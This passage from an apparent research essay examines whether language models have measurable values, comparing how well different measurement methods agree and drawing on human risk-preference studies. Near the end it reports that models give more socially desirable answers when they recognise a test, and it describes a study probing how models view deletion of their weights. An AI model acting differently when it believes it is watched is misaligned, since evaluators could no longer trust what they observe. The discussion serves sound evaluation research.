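These correlations are across people, so they correspond to the rarer studies that compare models with one another. Low reliability does not explain why they are so low. When 109 people repeated everything six months later, the average correlation between the two sessions was .68 for the questionnaires and .46 for the tasks. Correcting the .06 correlation for this unreliability raises it only to about .11.

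In a much larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Measures of different kinds correlated about .1 or less. Whether two measures were of the same kind and whether they concerned the same area of life together explained about 19 per cent of the variation in the correlations, while reliability explained less than 1 per cent. In people, then, agreement between measures depends more on their kind and the area of life they cover than on random error, which resembles Hung's finding that methods agree within families.

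People's choices and valuations also conflict. Many people choose a safer bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one, and some researchers conclude that people have no stable preferences and construct them for each task. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce some of this pattern. Suppose a lottery is worth $14 to someone who could have $15 for certain. If the noise in her choices has a standard deviation of $1, she will choose the $15 about 84 per cent of the time. If the noise in her valuations has a standard deviation of $4, she will value the lottery below $15 only about 60 per cent of the time. She therefore seems more cautious when choosing, even though her preference is the same in both tasks.

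If a person's preferences are stable and the noise in their answers is unbiased, both of their percentages should fall on the same side of 50. Group averages can differ more widely, because people differ in their preferences and in how noisy their answers are. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared 323 earlier experiments with what stable preferences would allow under their strictest assumptions, and could reject stability in only about 20 per cent. But when they linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations in newer data, they rejected it in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of experiments. The direction of the conflict varied, and a rejection could also mean that their assumptions about noise were wrong. The linked test is more informative, and researchers can run it easily on a language model because they can repeat both tasks many times.

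If weak agreement between measures proved that models have no values, it would also prove that people have no risk preferences, which some researchers might accept but Frey and colleagues do not. They found a general factor underlying the questionnaires and reported activities, and people's scores on it correlated .85 across six months. They also cite research on impulsivity in which reports by people who knew the person correlated about .5 with self-reports but only about .1 with behavioural tasks. On this evidence, the tasks are the weaker measure, and self-reports are informative.

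Researchers cannot assume the same about models. The closest equivalent to those outside reports is Contreras's study, in which models' self-reports correlated only .09 on average with people's ratings of what the models wrote. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer questionnaires consistently because they remember real occasions when they took or avoided risks. A model filling in a survey usually has no record of its earlier conversations. The human results therefore weaken the argument that models have no values, but they aren't evidence that models do.

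### The line between value and method

The explanations so far assume that a value is distinct from the method used to measure it. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, argues that this distinction is often unclear. Someone may be assertive at work but not at home, so a supervisor and a family member could describe them differently and both be accurate. An oral exam could be a flawed measure of knowledge or a good measure of the ability to explain it. Similarly, open-ended text may measure how much a model values security together with how readily it raises the subject unprompted, and a developer might care about both.

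Maul also points out that a method can distort the measurement of a value only if the value exists apart from that method. If "security" just means a score on a certain survey, the survey has nothing to distort. So researchers who attribute part of a score to the method are assuming that the model has a value to measure, which is the point in dispute.

One reply is to treat the assumption as a hypothesis. If a model has a general priority for security, that priority should influence its ratings, choices and writing, and a lack of agreement among them counts against the hypothesis. What counts as a method effect then depends on how researchers define the value, so they should fix the definition before testing.

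Marsh and colleagues treat traits and methods symmetrically, which also answers the complaint that the matrix dismisses real differences as noise. They quote Campbell and Fiske's remark that one tester's unwanted response set may be another tester's trait. But their approach doesn't show that either the traits or the methods correspond to anything inside a model.

### What strong agreement would prove

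Even close agreement between very different methods would leave that last question open. Lin applies a causal theory of validity, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists in whatever is being tested and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Good statistics cannot establish that the attribute exists. A model may consistently agree that it worries about the future, but human anxiety involves a lasting self and a body that can be harmed, and nobody has established that current models have either. Lin suggests defining counterparts of psychological concepts to suit computational systems, instead of assuming that the human concepts apply.

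Every method tests the same trained model, so training can also make different methods' results agree without giving the model a general priority. A model that has learned how a helpful assistant talks might present the same character in a survey, a dilemma and an essay. Serapio-García and colleagues obtained very high agreement between two questionnaires just by varying a short self-description in the prompt.

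A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which several families of models gave more socially desirable answers to personality questionnaires once they could infer that they were being evaluated. If a model recognises surveys, dilemmas and trade-offs as tests, its answers could agree closely across all three and still poorly predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

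A consistent self-presentation is a value, in the narrow sense that researchers use for models, if it also guides the model's behavior when nothing suggests a test, but not if it appears only in tests. Neither result would show whether the model cares about anything in the way a person does.

Researchers would learn more from changing a value on purpose than from computing another correlation. They could train a copy of a model to give more weight to security in one set of dilemmas, then measure the original and the copy with all four methods. If the copy also scored higher than the original on security in surveys, trade-offs and free text, but the same on benevolence, the methods would probably be measuring something in common. This could still be a new self-image, so the researchers would also need to observe the copy in ordinary tasks.

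### The claims that each pattern permits

Much of the disagreement about whether models "have values" comes from making a broader claim than the evidence permits.

| Pattern in the results | Claim about the model |
| --- | --- |
| The answer changes when the question is reworded | How it answered that question, and nothing more general |
| One method gives stable results across wordings and items | A priority as measured by that method |
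| Methods of one kind agree, but other kinds do not | A tendency in how it describes itself, chooses or writes, if shared bias is not the cause |
| Methods agree within one context but not in others | A priority in that kind of task |
| Methods agree on a profile, but equally well for mismatched models | A priority that current models seem to share, but nothing distinctive about this one |
| Different kinds of method agree on how models differ, and keep separate values apart | A general priority that is stronger in some models than in others |
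| The same, and the scores also forecast behaviour in ordinary use | A value in the narrow sense, which can support predictions about similar situations |

Claims about models' preferences already have practical consequences. Hung reports that in November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of the models it retires, questioning each model before retirement, and publishing the answers. Using five methods, Hung found no consistent differences between models in how they view the deletion of their weights, and he concludes that his study cannot measure this preference.

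That result should make readers cautious about a published interview in which one model seems to mind deletion more than another did. It matters less for the decision to keep the weights, because a policy that covers every retired model does not depend on telling them apart. On human oversight, by contrast, Hung's models kept roughly the same order when the method changed. A developer could reasonably say that some of those models accept oversight more readily than others across several kinds of trade-off and choice, but it would have to observe them under real oversight to say that they behave the same way there.
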